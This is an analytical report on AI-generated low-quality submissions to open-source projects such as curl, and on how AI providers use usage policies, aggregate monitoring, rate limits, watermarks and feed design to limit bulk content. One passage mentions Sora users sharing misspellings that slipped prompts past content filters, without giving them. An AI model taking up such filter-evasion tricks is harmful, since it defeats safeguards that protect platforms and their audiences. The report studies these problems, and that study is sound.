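Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 with rules on AI in contributions. Of these, 78% allowed AI assistance and 22% discouraged it. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, extended the search to 2,000 projects, added 36 well-known projects and organizations such as the Linux kernel, and found 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. About two-thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code.

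The second study expands the first, so the two aren't independent confirmation of each other. The rise from 78% to 83.3% is also weak evidence that projects are relaxing their rules, because both the sample and the categories changed.

Hora and colleagues also recorded what the policies threaten to do about AI slop. They found ten countermeasures, which appeared 188 times in total.

| Countermeasure | Times found |
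|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 |
| Ban or block the user | 39 |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 |
| Restrict new or external contributors | 9 |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 |
| Add instructions addressed to AI agents | 4 |
| Label the pull request | 4 |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 |

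The two most common measures take effect only after a person or program has judged a submission. Restricting newcomers, requiring approval, limiting numbers and closing to outsiders can reduce what arrives, but together they account for only 21 of the 188. A ban on autonomous agents could also help if the agents or their owners obey it. Under the policy of llama.cpp, a program for running AI models, such agents must delete the project from their list of targets.

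Closing bad submissions can at least be quick. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose title or label marked them as slop. They found 1,786 across 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed about level. Only 11 were merged, and half of the rejected ones were closed within about six and a half hours.

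That is the time from submission to closing, so it doesn't show how many minutes of work each one took. The total is also a lower bound, because many maintainers reject poor work without calling it slop. Labels would have helped little in this sample, since only 13.9% of the authors disclosed their AI use at the start.

Software can do some of the screening before a person looks. Baltes and colleagues propose that projects ask for evidence with every contribution, whether or not AI helped. For a bug fix, the contributor would supply a test that should fail on the old code and pass on the new code, and a computer would run it on both. This takes none of a reviewer's time and doesn't penalize careful use of AI, though it can't show whether anyone wanted the change. Short stories have no equivalent test, so an editor has to start reading each one.

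### Ending curl's payments

Projects that pay for submissions can remove the reward. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that more than 15% of the reports curl received in earlier years described real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Twelve days later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, told colleagues that fewer reports were arriving, although some were still slop.

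The lull didn't last. In *High-Quality Chaos*, an April post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg reported about twice as many submissions as in 2025, with 15–16% confirmed as vulnerabilities. By those figures, curl was receiving at least six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities as before. Reports that did not identify a vulnerability had also increased, by about three-quarters, though many described ordinary bugs.

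The better quality can't simply be credited to the end of the bounty, because other things changed too. Curl moved its reports to GitHub in February and back to HackerOne, a service for handling vulnerability reports, in March, and the AI tools were improving throughout. When Stenberg asked other maintainers, people from more than two dozen projects said they were seeing the same trend, and it seems unlikely that they had all just ended a bounty. The poll was informal, but it suggests that most of the change would have happened without ending the bounty. The case shows more clearly that ending payment doesn't necessarily reduce the workload.

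### Caps, fees, vouching and closure

The same queue can show what other limits would do. The results depend on who sends the items and how the senders respond, so the table lists an assumption for each limit.

| Limit | Assumption | Items reaching reviewers per day | Daily change in backlog | Human items lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 16 | +6 | 0 |
| Screen | Rejects 70% of AI items and 5% of human ones | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
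| Cap of one item per person per day | Two people send all the AI items | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Same cap | Eight people send one AI item each | 16 | +6 | 0 |
| Fee | Deters 75% of AI items and 10% of human ones | 9.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vouching | Admits all 6 items from known people, 1 of 2 from human newcomers and 1 of 8 AI items | 8 | −2 | 1 |
| Closure | Nobody gets around it | 0 | −10 | 8, delayed or lost |

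When a few people send most of the items, a cap burdens honest contributors less than any other limit, though it restricts anyone with a good reason to submit a lot. In September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service limited authors to three new titles a day. That still allows 1,095 books a year, so the rule restricts almost only mass producers, who can evade it by opening more accounts. The AI coding project Kilo Code asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at once. GitHub began letting projects set such limits for outsiders in June 2026, according to Baltes and colleagues.

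Caps would have had less effect on the slop that Raskin and colleagues collected. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 authors. Most had sent only one, although one had sent 52. Even a lifetime limit of one per person would have stopped at most 712 of the requests, or 40%.

A fee shifts some of the burden of review to the sender, but it also charges volunteers for helping. A refundable deposit would be fairer if the project chose the right condition for a refund. If curl took a $20 deposit and returned it only for confirmed vulnerabilities, a reporter would lose $19 on average at 2025's confirmation rate of 5%, and $17 at 2026's rate of about 15%. The deposit would therefore hardly distinguish good reporters from bad ones. If curl also refunded reports of ordinary bugs, which were about 43% of those it received earlier in 2026, the average loss would fall to about $8. Someone would still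 have to decide each refund, and even a small deposit could exclude students and people in poor countries.

Vouching relies on someone the project already trusts. Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, requires its team's approval before anyone submits a significant change. This saves contributors from writing code that nobody wants, but the team has to read the proposals. Ghostty, a terminal program, instead keeps a public list of people who have submitted bad AI work, which other projects can use to block them. A mistaken entry could therefore get someone blocked from many other projects.

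Since October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. This spares arXiv's volunteer moderators some work by relying on journal and conference reviewers, who are short of time too. Researchers also have to wait longer to share such papers, which defeats part of the purpose of a preprint.

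Closing submissions gives reviewers immediate relief. With no new items, the team in the example could clear its backlog of 180 in 18 days. But if everyone waits and submits on the day submissions reopen, 288 items will arrive at once. The team would have had the same backlog if it had stayed open, because the original 180 items would have grown by 6 a day for 18 days. Closing reduces the total work only if some people never come back, and those may be people the project wanted to keep.

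*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, closed to submissions in February 2023 after a flood of machine-written stories, and reopened the following month. The curl project refused vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, although customers with paid support contracts kept their usual service. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One report reached him by email, and he ignored it. The maintainers rested, reviewed new features and had no emergencies.

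Stenberg expected that reports might have queued up during the closure. The September 2 release of curl, prepared over a period that included the closure, fixed nine vulnerabilities. The next release, six weeks later, fixed 22. The increase could come from delayed reports, better tools or both. By late October, the maintainers again felt "strained, overloaded". The month off had restored the reviewers' energy but hadn't changed the rate at which reports arrived.

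### The contributors who go missing

Hora and colleagues warn that these countermeasures may make it harder for legitimate contributors to take part, and say it is unclear whether bans, limits on newcomers or closure are sustainable. Neither they nor Hora and Robbes measured the effect, and both leave this to future research.

The evidence so far is indirect. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, only 4.1% of authors protested when a project flagged or closed their work. But a newcomer may leave without protesting, especially if nobody explains the decision, and maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may have mistaken beginners' work for AI output. One project's bot counts a new GitHub account among its reasons for suspicion, and any first-time contributor might have one.

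Raskin and colleagues also cite an analysis of 294 projects, which found that as the number of pull requests rose in 2025, the share accepted fell, and it fell further for one-time contributors than for others. This could mean that newcomers were sending worse work, that reviewers had become more suspicious of them, or both. AI policies seem to have some good effects. Hora and colleagues cite research on 385 policies that found more disclosure and richer discussion during review after projects adopted them. But such data don't include people who read the policy and never submitted anything.

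The loss also matters to reviewers, because some newcomers later become reviewers. In the vouching example, the project loses one human newcomer's item a day, or 365 a year. If each item comes from a different person and one in 50 of those people would have become a regular reviewer, the project loses about seven future reviewers a year. A limit that saves reviewers time over a month could therefore worsen the shortage of reviewers within a few years.

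### When the reports are right

Screens are least useful when most submissions are correct. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, wrote that curl had finished checking 809 potential problems found by two AI scanning tools. About 15% were real, so roughly 120 fixes came with nearly 690 checks that found no real problem. A better tool could have spared the maintainers most of that work.

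A year later, accuracy was no longer the main difficulty. Curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source programs for vulnerabilities, and on November 5, 2026, received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reported that 41 identified real problems, but the maintainers judged only five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and treated the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Many concerned situations no user was known to have encountered. Anthropic often suggested a fix, but most fixes still took human effort, and 11 bugs remained unfixed when Stenberg wrote. He suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

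Nobody acted badly here, and curl had asked for the scan. A screen that rejected only false reports would have let 41 of the 45 through. Refusing all AI-assisted reports would be worse, because Stenberg says every recent report has involved AI to some extent. In September, a researcher at Anthropic had used the same scanner to find a flaw that Stenberg described on daniel.haxx.se as one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. Under difficult conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

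Other projects are likely to face the same gap between finding flaws and fixing them. In the April post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg predicted that some would struggle with their growing backlogs unless they gained more maintainers. Attackers can use the same AI tools to find flaws before a project has time to fix them. Even after a fix is released, users aren't protected until they install it, which Stenberg expected to take even longer.

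Curl can't simply dismiss minor flaws, because reporters can appeal to the organizers of CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. One such dispute lasted from February to June 2026, and curl had to explain its decision three times before it won. Since October 26, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions fall below high severity. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but hopes more people will share it. The change also puts curl's users at some risk, because attackers can now read about minor flaws before a fixed version is available.

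Having senders do more of the work can also increase capacity. Stenberg asks reporters to write a short summary themselves, include a program that reproduces the flaw and offer a fix. He also suggests that anyone with several findings ask how the project wants to receive them, perhaps at a slow pace. When the 45 findings arrived together, he had to spread them out himself by entering them in curl's tracker over several days. If better preparation halved the time each item took, the reviewers in the example could clear 20 a day, enough to handle all 16 without turning anyone away.

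## What AI providers can do through rules and monitoring

If one person sends AI-written reports to 50 projects, a reviewer at one of them, such as curl, sees a single report from a stranger, while the AI provider may handle the writing of all 50. The provider can also act before anyone has to read the reports. It can forbid a use in its usage policy, watch for that use, and warn or restrict the accounts behind it.

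### What the policies forbid

Early usage policies dealt mostly with content that is harmful in itself. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 AI developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Misinformation or disinformation appeared in 26 policies, as did harassment or abuse, but political content appeared in only nine and plagiarism in four. Anthropic's policy named 69 uses, OpenAI's 46, and the startup Writer's 14. These counts don't show which policies are strictest, because Klyman counted a use only where the wording was nearly identical, and one broad sentence can prohibit more than ten narrow ones.

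Klyman also found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies. Some can hardly enforce them at all, since 12 of the 30 developers let people download their main model. Meta's 2023 license for Llama 2 prohibited spam, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human-made, but Meta can't see what anyone does with a downloaded copy. Google's December 2024 policy prohibited claiming that a human alone had made AI content, but only if the aim was to deceive. The 2024 terms of Midjourney, an image generator, barred making pictures for political campaigns.

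OpenAI and Anthropic both updated their policies in the fall of 2026. The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Banned, without a definition | Banned, without a definition |
| Bulk content | No limit on volume, but networks of outlets may not hide a common source | No specific rule |
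| Undisclosed AI authorship | No bots posing as humans, no fake personas, and no AI-assisted work submitted without proper permission or attribution | No academic dishonesty, deceit or impersonation |
| Political persuasion | Allowed unless it involves deception, intimidation or disruption of elections | No campaigning or lobbying |

AI slop mostly falls outside both policies. Neither company has a rule on quality, so a case against a mass producer would probably have to rely on the word "spam". An earlier version of Anthropic's policy banned spam in the same words, although the company has revised its political rules in every version, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

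Until November, Anthropic had a rule that came closer. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the new policy with the 2025 version, which classed automatically generated content published for outside readers as a high-risk use and required customers to have a person review it and to disclose that AI was involved. If Inception Point AI had made its podcasts with Claude, it would have met the disclosure requirement, because its hosts said they were AI, but it would probably have failed the review requirement, because nobody checked most of the episodes. The new high-risk list doesn't include automated publishing. Anthropic says its high-risk rules exist to protect individuals, such as a patient or a job applicant, and a crowded podcast catalog doesn't harm any particular person.

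Anthropic tightened its wording on one kind of bulk content. Users may not spread material through outlets that only appear to be independent, or plant content with a misleading origin for search engines and AI systems to use. The rule applies to hiding the common source, so a company that openly publishes thousands of shows under its own name doesn't break it.

The two providers differ most on political self-promotion. OpenAI's ban on campaigning would cover the pictures of an Argentine candidate as a soldier, whether or not they were labeled. Its ban on lobbying would probably cover activists' use of shooting victims' recreated voices to lobby Congress. Anthropic allows campaign work but prohibits false or misleading information about candidates. The Philadelphia sheriff's invented news stories would break that rule, but a speech that only flattered the sheriff would not. Outside politics,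 someone who has a chatbot write boastful posts under their own name probably breaks neither company's rules.

A broad political ban has drawbacks too. In June 2024, Anthropic prohibited advocacy for any candidate, party or issue, so a resident could not have used Claude to write a leaflet in favor of a bike lane. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban after users said it blocked legitimate work. In 2026 the company also dropped its blanket ban on targeting voters with messages based on their personal profiles. OpenAI's wording may still rule out the leaflet. Its ban can cover campaign material that does harm only in bulk, but it does so by restricting local volunteers as well.

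Reviewer overload is the harm furthest from what the rules cover. Anthropic expressly allows security research within an authorized bug bounty or disclosure program, and most people who report flaws to curl are doing that. Its guidance on AI agents lists examples of "scaled abuse" such as spamming government services, emergency systems and crisis helplines, but sending accurate bug reports to tired volunteers has little in common with these. The rule on permission and attribution would cover a pull request whose author hid the use of AI from a project that requires disclosure, but not fifty pull requests that disclosed it. Marchal and colleagues recorded an incident in which researchers sent US state legislators mass emails written by GPT-3. Anthropic now prohibits automated messages to officials at scale only if they conceal their artificial origin.

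Anthropic's ban on behavior that circumvents "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services" could reach further than any of these rules. If Stack Overflow bans AI answers, or a video site caps daily uploads, someone who uses Claude to get around the rule is also breaking Anthropic's policy. The provider can rely on the platform's decision about what is unwanted. But to enforce the clause, it would have to know that the user had posted the text there, and it usually doesn't.

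### What a provider can and can't see

A provider sees users' instructions, which can reveal a purpose that the output hides. For example, 200 reviews of a toaster may look like the work of 200 customers, but a single prompt asking for 200 reviews in different voices is strong evidence that they are fake. The provider also knows how much each account produces, and it can link accounts that share a payment card or send nearly identical prompts, much as Google links related channels.

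An AI provider usually can't see where its output goes. Three thousand scripts about pollen might become podcasts, entries in a health app, or a test that someone deletes the next day. The provider also has no view counts, and the number of files it generates is an even poorer guide to harm than the number of uploads to a platform, because many files never leave the user's computer.

Monitoring is also harder when a company builds an app on a provider's model, because the app's requests may all arrive through one account, so the provider sees one large customer instead of thousands of users. OpenAI requires prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for an app that only uses a model to run its own features. A producer can also get a video's script, voices and pictures from different sources, so that no provider sees the whole video.

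### Looking for patterns without reading every chat

Anthropic's description of Clio in December 2024 was the first detailed public account of how a provider can study all this traffic at once. A model first summarizes what the user wanted in each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. The system converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm then uses these numbers to sort the summaries into clusters. A model gives each cluster a title, such as "write product descriptions for online shops", and a description. The system groups related clusters under broader headings, which analysts can browse like a table of contents.

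Clio protects privacy at several points. The summaries and descriptions are supposed to omit personal details, and a model checks the finished clusters and removes any that could still identify someone. Clio also discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.

The minimum number of accounts required for a cluster to appear affects which kinds of bulk use an analyst can find. With a minimum of 50, a cluster appears if 60 unconnected people each generate one history script a day. A company that generates 3,000 pollen scripts from three accounts would not appear, although it produces far more content. The provider can easily find that company by counting requests per account. Clusters are more useful for finding the unconnected users, who are also the group that platforms find hardest to detect.

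Anthropic reported a case close to within-policy harm. It used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam meant to raise websites in search results. No single conversation broke the usage policy, but the company judged that the coordination did, and removed the network. If the same people had written the same pages without coordinating, Anthropic would have had only the undefined word "spam" as grounds for removing them.

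The brief account omits the network's size and how staff ruled out innocent explanations, such as many people copying a template from the same online course. To remove the network, staff also had to trace the cluster back to particular accounts, so the system protects users from casual inspection but not from an investigation.

Sumers and colleagues' system for monitoring computer use applies a similar method within one account. A model summarizes each exchange and then summarizes the summaries, so a reviewer can see that 10,000 individually harmless clicks make up a click farm.

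Anthropic has since used aggregate analysis to study election-related use. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), it used a tool called Anthropic Insights to analyze 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% violated its election rules. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting was more than 5% on Election Day and that misuse stayed rare.

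If the 0.002% applies to the whole sample, it amounts to five conversations, and another week could easily have produced two or ten. The sample came from the consumer app, but anyone who wanted to generate thousands of political posts would more likely connect their own software to the model. The figure counts only breaches of the rules, so it excludes flattering but permitted campaign material. For this purpose, the same tool could more usefully count the requests for content to persuade other people and the number of accounts that made most of them.

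### What threat reports and ban counts show

Providers also publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance and fraud, but not bulk low-quality content. About 40 pages are on influence operations and four are on scams and fraud. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical, so the report has the same weakness as the news stories that Marchal and colleagues relied on.

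The closest cases involve persuasion for hire. In a March 2025 report, Anthropic described a professional "influence-as-a-service" operation as the most novel misuse it had found. By September 2026 it had seen state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. All of them used deception, which was already against the rules. Content that deceives nobody wouldn't qualify for a threat report, however much of it there was.

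Anthropic bans many more accounts than the reports suggest. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

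These totals aren't broken down by reason, so they don't show how many bans concerned bulk content. Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve, and one spammer who uses software to open a thousand accounts can add a thousand bans to the count. The eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, better detection, or a campaign against one kind of account. Some bans were mistakes, since 42,000 people won their appeals.

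Enforcement also costs the provider money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated in its IPO filing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company warned that tighter restrictions on them could slow its growth. Customers who mass-produce permitted content would be in addition to that share. A provider that restricts them loses revenue, while the benefits, such as fewer dull podcasts, go to other companies' users.

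### Measures short of a ban

A ban is a poor response to someone who may have broken no rule. Anthropic's policy now lists warnings and access limits alongside throttling (slowing an account down), suspension and termination. Rijo points out that the 2025 text didn't mention warnings or limits, although the company had already said publicly in January 2026 that it issued warnings. The new text also lets Anthropic act when it suspects a violation, whereas the old one required it to learn of one. Suspicion seems a reasonable basis for a warning but a weak one for closing a business's account, and the policy uses the same threshold for both.

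Klyman notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to respond to illegal use with graduated measures, such as warnings, restricted functions and suspension. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and business customers, but does not require them to enforce those policies.

Reviewing business customers in advance is an older method. According to OpenAI's record of policy changes, the company clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit apps for generating tweets or Instagram posts, in effect an early rule against bulk social media content. Developers had to submit their apps for review. In October 2022, OpenAI let them launch without waiting for approval, and on November 9 it replaced registration with monitoring. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, which let anyone generate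 tweets. OpenAI could hardly have reviewed every user in advance after that, but advance review remains practical for the few thousand customers who buy the most.

A provider could respond in stages to a podcast company that makes 3,000 episodes a week. It might first ask what the scripts are for and whether listeners know that AI wrote them. It could then require disclosure and human checking, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did for automated publishing. If the company kept publishing unchecked episodes, the provider could limit it to the number its staff can check. Four employees who each listen for 30 hours a week can check 720 ten-minute episodes, so the limit would cut output by 76% unless the company hired more listeners. The provider would suspend the company only if it lied or opened new accounts to avoid the limit.

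This applies to one customer after an inquiry, unlike the general price and output limits that a provider can build into its product. It is unclear whether it would work. Anthropic's published figures cover bans and appeals, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning was enough.

### Objections to a larger role for providers

The most serious objection to monitoring for slop is privacy. Unlike a posted video, a prompt may contain a draft, a medical worry or a business plan that the writer never meant to show anyone. Monitoring would subject ordinary users to a kind of scrutiny that people mostly accept when the aim is to stop bombs and child abuse.

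A provider can reduce the intrusion by starting with data that doesn't require reading conversations, such as request counts and shared payment cards. It could examine summaries of conversations only for accounts with extreme volume, and let staff open the conversations only if the summaries raise a specific concern. That would leave nearly all private users alone, since few people generate 3,000 scripts a week for themselves. It would not help when the activity is spread across many small accounts, because the provider would have to analyze everyone's conversations to find the pattern. Such analysis seems hard to justify for harm as mild as a crowded feed, except perhaps for research that never leads back to individual accounts.

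Legitimate bulk users have a different complaint, because a translation agency or a shop with 20,000 products may look just like a content farm in the logs. Suppose 1,000 accounts each generate more than 10,000 similar texts a month, and 50 of them make slop. A screen that catches 80% of the slop accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 40 slop producers and about 48 honest businesses. Banning every flagged account would therefore deprive more businesses than slop producers of their tools, while answering a question about their use would take each business perhaps ten minutes.

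Honest bulk users could also identify themselves beforehand. Anthropic already runs programs through which security and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar register for translators and shops would spare them repeated inquiries, though the paperwork would burden small firms more than large ones. Klyman's warning that scrupulous enforcement can limit beneficial uses applies to these users as much as to researchers.

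When rules are unclear, customers can't tell in advance what a provider will treat as spam. Providers could publish examples of what they do and don't count as spam, as the European Commission has done for deepfakes. Until they do, they should respond to a first offense under a vague rule with an explanation rather than a penalty. Anthropic has taken one step in this direction by stating that an automatic block is not in itself evidence of a violation.

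Some people will object to a provider judging quality at all, because its mistakes could keep work from being made, whereas critics who were wrong about kitsch could not stop anyone from painting it. If YouTube refuses to recommend a strange cartoon, its maker can still show it elsewhere, but if the model provider refuses to help make it, the cartoon may never exist on any platform.

This is a good reason for providers to leave judgments of taste to others, but they can still act on conduct. A platform that has found a group of channels evading its rules could send the provider a sample of their scripts. The provider could search its records for the accounts used to write them, then warn or limit those accounts. The platform would judge the content, since it can see both the content and its audience, and the provider would identify the source. Anthropic says it already shares intelligence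 about malicious operations with industry partners. Extending this to slop would require safeguards against false reports, since a rival could submit someone else's scripts. It would also work only if the provider had kept the conversations.

A determined producer can also move to another provider or download a model. Pollen scripts don't need the best model, so provider measures will probably do little to stop people who make slop for a living. These measures may work better on people who don't realize they are causing a problem. The researchers who sent the Linux security list the same few bugs wanted to help, and most would probably not have reported them if they had known others already had. If a provider's model had found the same flaw for 30 people that week, the provider could have told the other 29, before they reported it, that someone else had already found it.

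## What AI providers can do through product design

Providers can change a product without accusing anyone of misuse. For example, they could tell 29 people that someone has already found their bug. Before a user does anything wrong, providers also decide how many images an account can make in a day, what each image costs, whether a visible mark stays on the file, and how easily users can post it elsewhere. These choices apply to everyone, so the provider doesn't have to identify spammers, but they also restrict people who do no harm.

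### Daily limits and prices

In late 2025, OpenAI cut free use of its video generator Sora 2 to six videos a day, and Google cut free use of its image model Nano Banana Pro to two images a day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI and Google quietly limit free Sora, Nano Banana Pro*. They did so because they were short of computing power. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said OpenAI's chips were "melting". A company can lift such a limit as soon as it buys more chips, and neither company seems to have measured whether the cuts reduced low-quality content.

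Meta also has a free daily limit on AI images and videos. A user who reaches it can wait or buy a larger allowance. Meta counts usage across all the profiles linked in a user's Accounts Center, so adding a linked profile does not raise the limit. Limits that count each profile separately are easier to avoid.

Paid plans usually discourage restraint, because the heaviest users get the largest allowances and subscribers pay nothing extra for each image until they reach the limit. According to a reply on Google's developer forum, under the heading *Error message*, the Google AI Pro plan typically allows up to 1,000 images a day, though a forum reply is weak evidence of a plan's terms. If such a plan cost $20 a month, a subscriber who made 1,000 images every day would pay less than a tenth of a cent per image.

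Video costs more to generate, and the same plan has tighter limits on it. The plan's 1,000 monthly credits buy 50 videos from Google's faster model or 10 from its best one. At $20 a month, each video costs 40 cents or $2. A video that earns 80 cents in advertising would make money at 40 cents but not at $2.

A provider could discourage bulk use by charging more per image as volume rises. Suppose the first 50 images a day are free, the next 450 cost one cent each, and any beyond that cost five cents each. Someone who makes 60 images in a day would pay ten cents, while someone who makes 1,000 would pay $29.50. Shops with large catalogs would need an exception, perhaps through the kind of register that already exists for security researchers.

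### Marks, detectors and posting

When the Sora app launched, every Sora video carried a visible watermark and provenance metadata, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). OpenAI's system card, *Sora 2*, describes a watermark that moves around the picture, which makes it harder to crop out. The card lists the moving watermark among the measures for OpenAI's own app and website, so videos made with the model in other companies' apps may not have had one.

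In an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms labeled Gemini's files far more often than Kling AI's. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how a provider's marking choices affect labeling, though the platforms' own choices also affected the result. A visible mark that reads "Made with AI" would be harder to misunderstand than a company's logo. Providers may be tempted to sell unmarked files as a premium feature, which would remove the marks from the files of the people who produce the most.

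OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a video or its sound back to Sora "with high accuracy". A tool like this can still work after someone has stripped the metadata, but platforms can't use it while it stays internal. The provider could let platforms submit a file and receive a yes or no. It would have to restrict access, because anyone with unlimited tries could keep editing a video until the answer changed. A platform that checked a million uploads a day with ten providers would send ten million queries a day, so a single service run jointly by the providers would be more practical.

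Such a service also has to outlast the products it covers. Since closing Sora, OpenAI has said it will permanently delete the data from people's use of it, after any final chance to export their videos (OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). If that data includes the records behind the search tools, nobody will be able to use the tools to trace clips that still circulate. Keeping a fingerprint of each video would allow tracing without storing the video itself.

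The last step is posting. Users of Vibes, Meta's feed of AI videos, can send what they make straight to Instagram and Facebook (Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025)). A provider could slow down bulk posting by asking users to watch each video first. If that takes ten seconds, someone who posts three videos a day loses half a minute, and someone who posts 1,000 loses almost three hours. However, a script could fake the viewing, or download the files and post them by another route.

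### Sora and Vibes

A provider that runs its own feed can control both what people make and what others see. OpenAI and Meta both launched feeds of AI video in September 2025 and said very different things about what they wanted to avoid.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in his launch post for Sora that AI video could end in an "RL-optimized slop feed", one that uses reinforcement learning to keep people watching. In the post, as Messina quotes it on Product Hunt, Altman said he wanted most users to look back over six months and feel that Sora had made their lives better. He said OpenAI would discontinue the service if it couldn't achieve that.

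OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) explains how the company tried to keep that promise. The ranking favored creativity over passive scrolling and gave priority to people the user had some connection to. Users could tell the algorithm in ordinary language what they wanted to see. Teenagers had default limits on continuous scrolling, and OpenAI said it would periodically poll users about their well-being. It also excluded some content from the feed, including "low quality content where the primary purpose is engagement bait". This is a rare example of a provider's written rule against slop. The rule limited only distribution, so people could still make such videos and post them elsewhere, and it did not define "low quality".

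OpenAI had some success in getting people to create. Nearly all users made something on their first day, and 70% did so when they returned, according to *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI investor. But when more viewers become makers, more videos compete for each viewer. If every returning user watched 28 videos, and the 70% who create made two each, the average video would get 20 views. Makers who want a larger audience have to look for it on TikTok or Facebook, where Sora's feed rules don't apply.

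*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. Some commenters predicted that older people on Facebook would believe the clips once someone had removed the watermark. Others suspected that other commenters were bots, complained of inconsistent moderation, or shared misspellings that got prompts past the filters. The researchers chose videos with at least ten comments and ignored very short remarks, so the study shows what kinds of complaints existed but not how common they were.

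The Sora app reached the top of the US App Store soon after its debut, but new downloads fell by 32% between November and December (Engadget, *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that daily users peaked at about a million and then fell by more than half, while Sora lost roughly $1 million a day. If that loss and the lower user count describe the same period, OpenAI was losing at least $2 a day on each user. The videos were so cheap for users to produce partly because the company was willing to take that loss.

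On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down (AP, 2026). The app and website closed on April 26, and the service for outside developers was due to end on September 24. The announcement came just under six months after the launch, close to the deadline in Altman's promise. But The Verge, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, attributed the decision to heavy use of computing power without enough revenue. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the results of its well-being polls, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the feed principles worked.

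When Meta announced Vibes, it mentioned no limit on output or rule on quality. It promised a feed that would become more personalized over time and tools for remixing other people's videos. That November, Meta's *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (2025) presented a more than tenfold rise in media generation in the Meta AI app as a sign of success. Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in early 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). In August, Meta's help pages still described Vibes apps and websites as available, though not in every country.

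The feed with published safeguards closed, while the one without them survived. I wouldn't read much into that, because these are only two cases and Meta can afford to subsidize video from its advertising business.

### Selling the tool and cleaning up afterward

Meta sells larger allowances for making AI content, runs a feed of it called Vibes, and decides how widely it spreads on Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would add "a whole new category of content, which is AI generated" (404 Media's *Zuckerberg*). He later said the company would add a "huge corpus" of it to its recommendation system, according to Engadget's *Meta will add a 'huge corpus' of AI content*, and Meta's finance chief reported that Vibes users had generated more than 20 billion images. Meta also decides which Reels are original enough to promote. If it applied that rule strictly to AI videos,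 it would reduce the audience for the kind of content it sells allowances to make.

Being both the AI provider and the platform has advantages. When someone sends a Vibes video to Instagram, Meta can know without running a detector that AI made it. It can count the views such videos get and limit their share of the feed. It also bears some of the loss if people get bored and leave, whereas a provider without a platform bears almost none.

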